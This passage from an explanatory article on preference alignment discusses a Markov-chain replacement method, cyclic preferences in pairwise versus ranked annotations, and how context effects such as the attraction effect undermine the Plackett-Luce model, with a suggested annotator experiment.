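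Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose a different procedure, which starts with a response from the original model and repeatedly replaces it, favouring replacements that people prefer to the current response. They prove that if the cyclic part of people's preferences is small, the first replacement gives nearly the same result as ordinary RLHF with each response's average preference as its reward. The cyclic part starts to matter at the second replacement, and further replacements add little. A similar procedure for Nash learning behaves in almost the same way. If the cyclic part is as small for individual responses as it is in the Arena votes, both methods should produce models close to those from RLHF.

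Developers can use these methods with rankings as well as pairs. Splitting the rankings from Condorcet's three groups into pairs preserves the cyclic majorities, so a general preference model can learn them. Developers need to collect separate pairs only to capture a cycle within one person's preferences, which a ranking can't represent.

### Whether a third response changes the choice between two

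Consumer researchers have described several context effects, in which a third option can change the choice between two others, contrary to Plackett-Luce. In the similarity effect, a near-copy of an option takes most of its choices from the option it resembles. In the compromise effect, a middle option gains by looking like a safe compromise. In the attraction effect, an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes people more likely to choose A.

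Suppose annotators split evenly between A, a short, correct explanation of the sky, and B, a long, thorough one. A third response is then added that is as short as A but contains an obvious error. It is clearly worse than A, but comparing it with B still means weighing brevity against thoroughness. Some undecided annotators may now choose A because it is clearly better than the third response. Plackett-Luce can't represent such an increase in A's share, because under that model adding a response can only reduce how often people pick A as the best.

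A developer could test this by having some annotators compare only A and B while others rank A, B and C. Under Plackett-Luce, the same share should prefer A to B in both groups. With about 200 people per group, a rise from 50% to 60% would be two standard errors. The translation study by Song and colleagues gives some reason to expect that what else is on the screen matters, because people marked an error shared by two translations far more often when they saw them side by side. But those people were finding errors, not choosing between responses.

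If context effects are common, scores from pairwise comparisons can differ from scores from rankings even with many careful annotators. Neither would be the obvious choice, because a chatbot user usually sees only one response.

Seeing all the responses together could also remove some cycles for a good reason. The annotator who preferred Q to P and R to Q ignored a small loss of accuracy each time, but the two losses together were large enough to matter. Someone ranking P, Q and R together might notice this and weigh accuracy against readability once for all three. The ranking would still not show the cycle, but the annotator might well consider it a better judgement than the separate comparisons.
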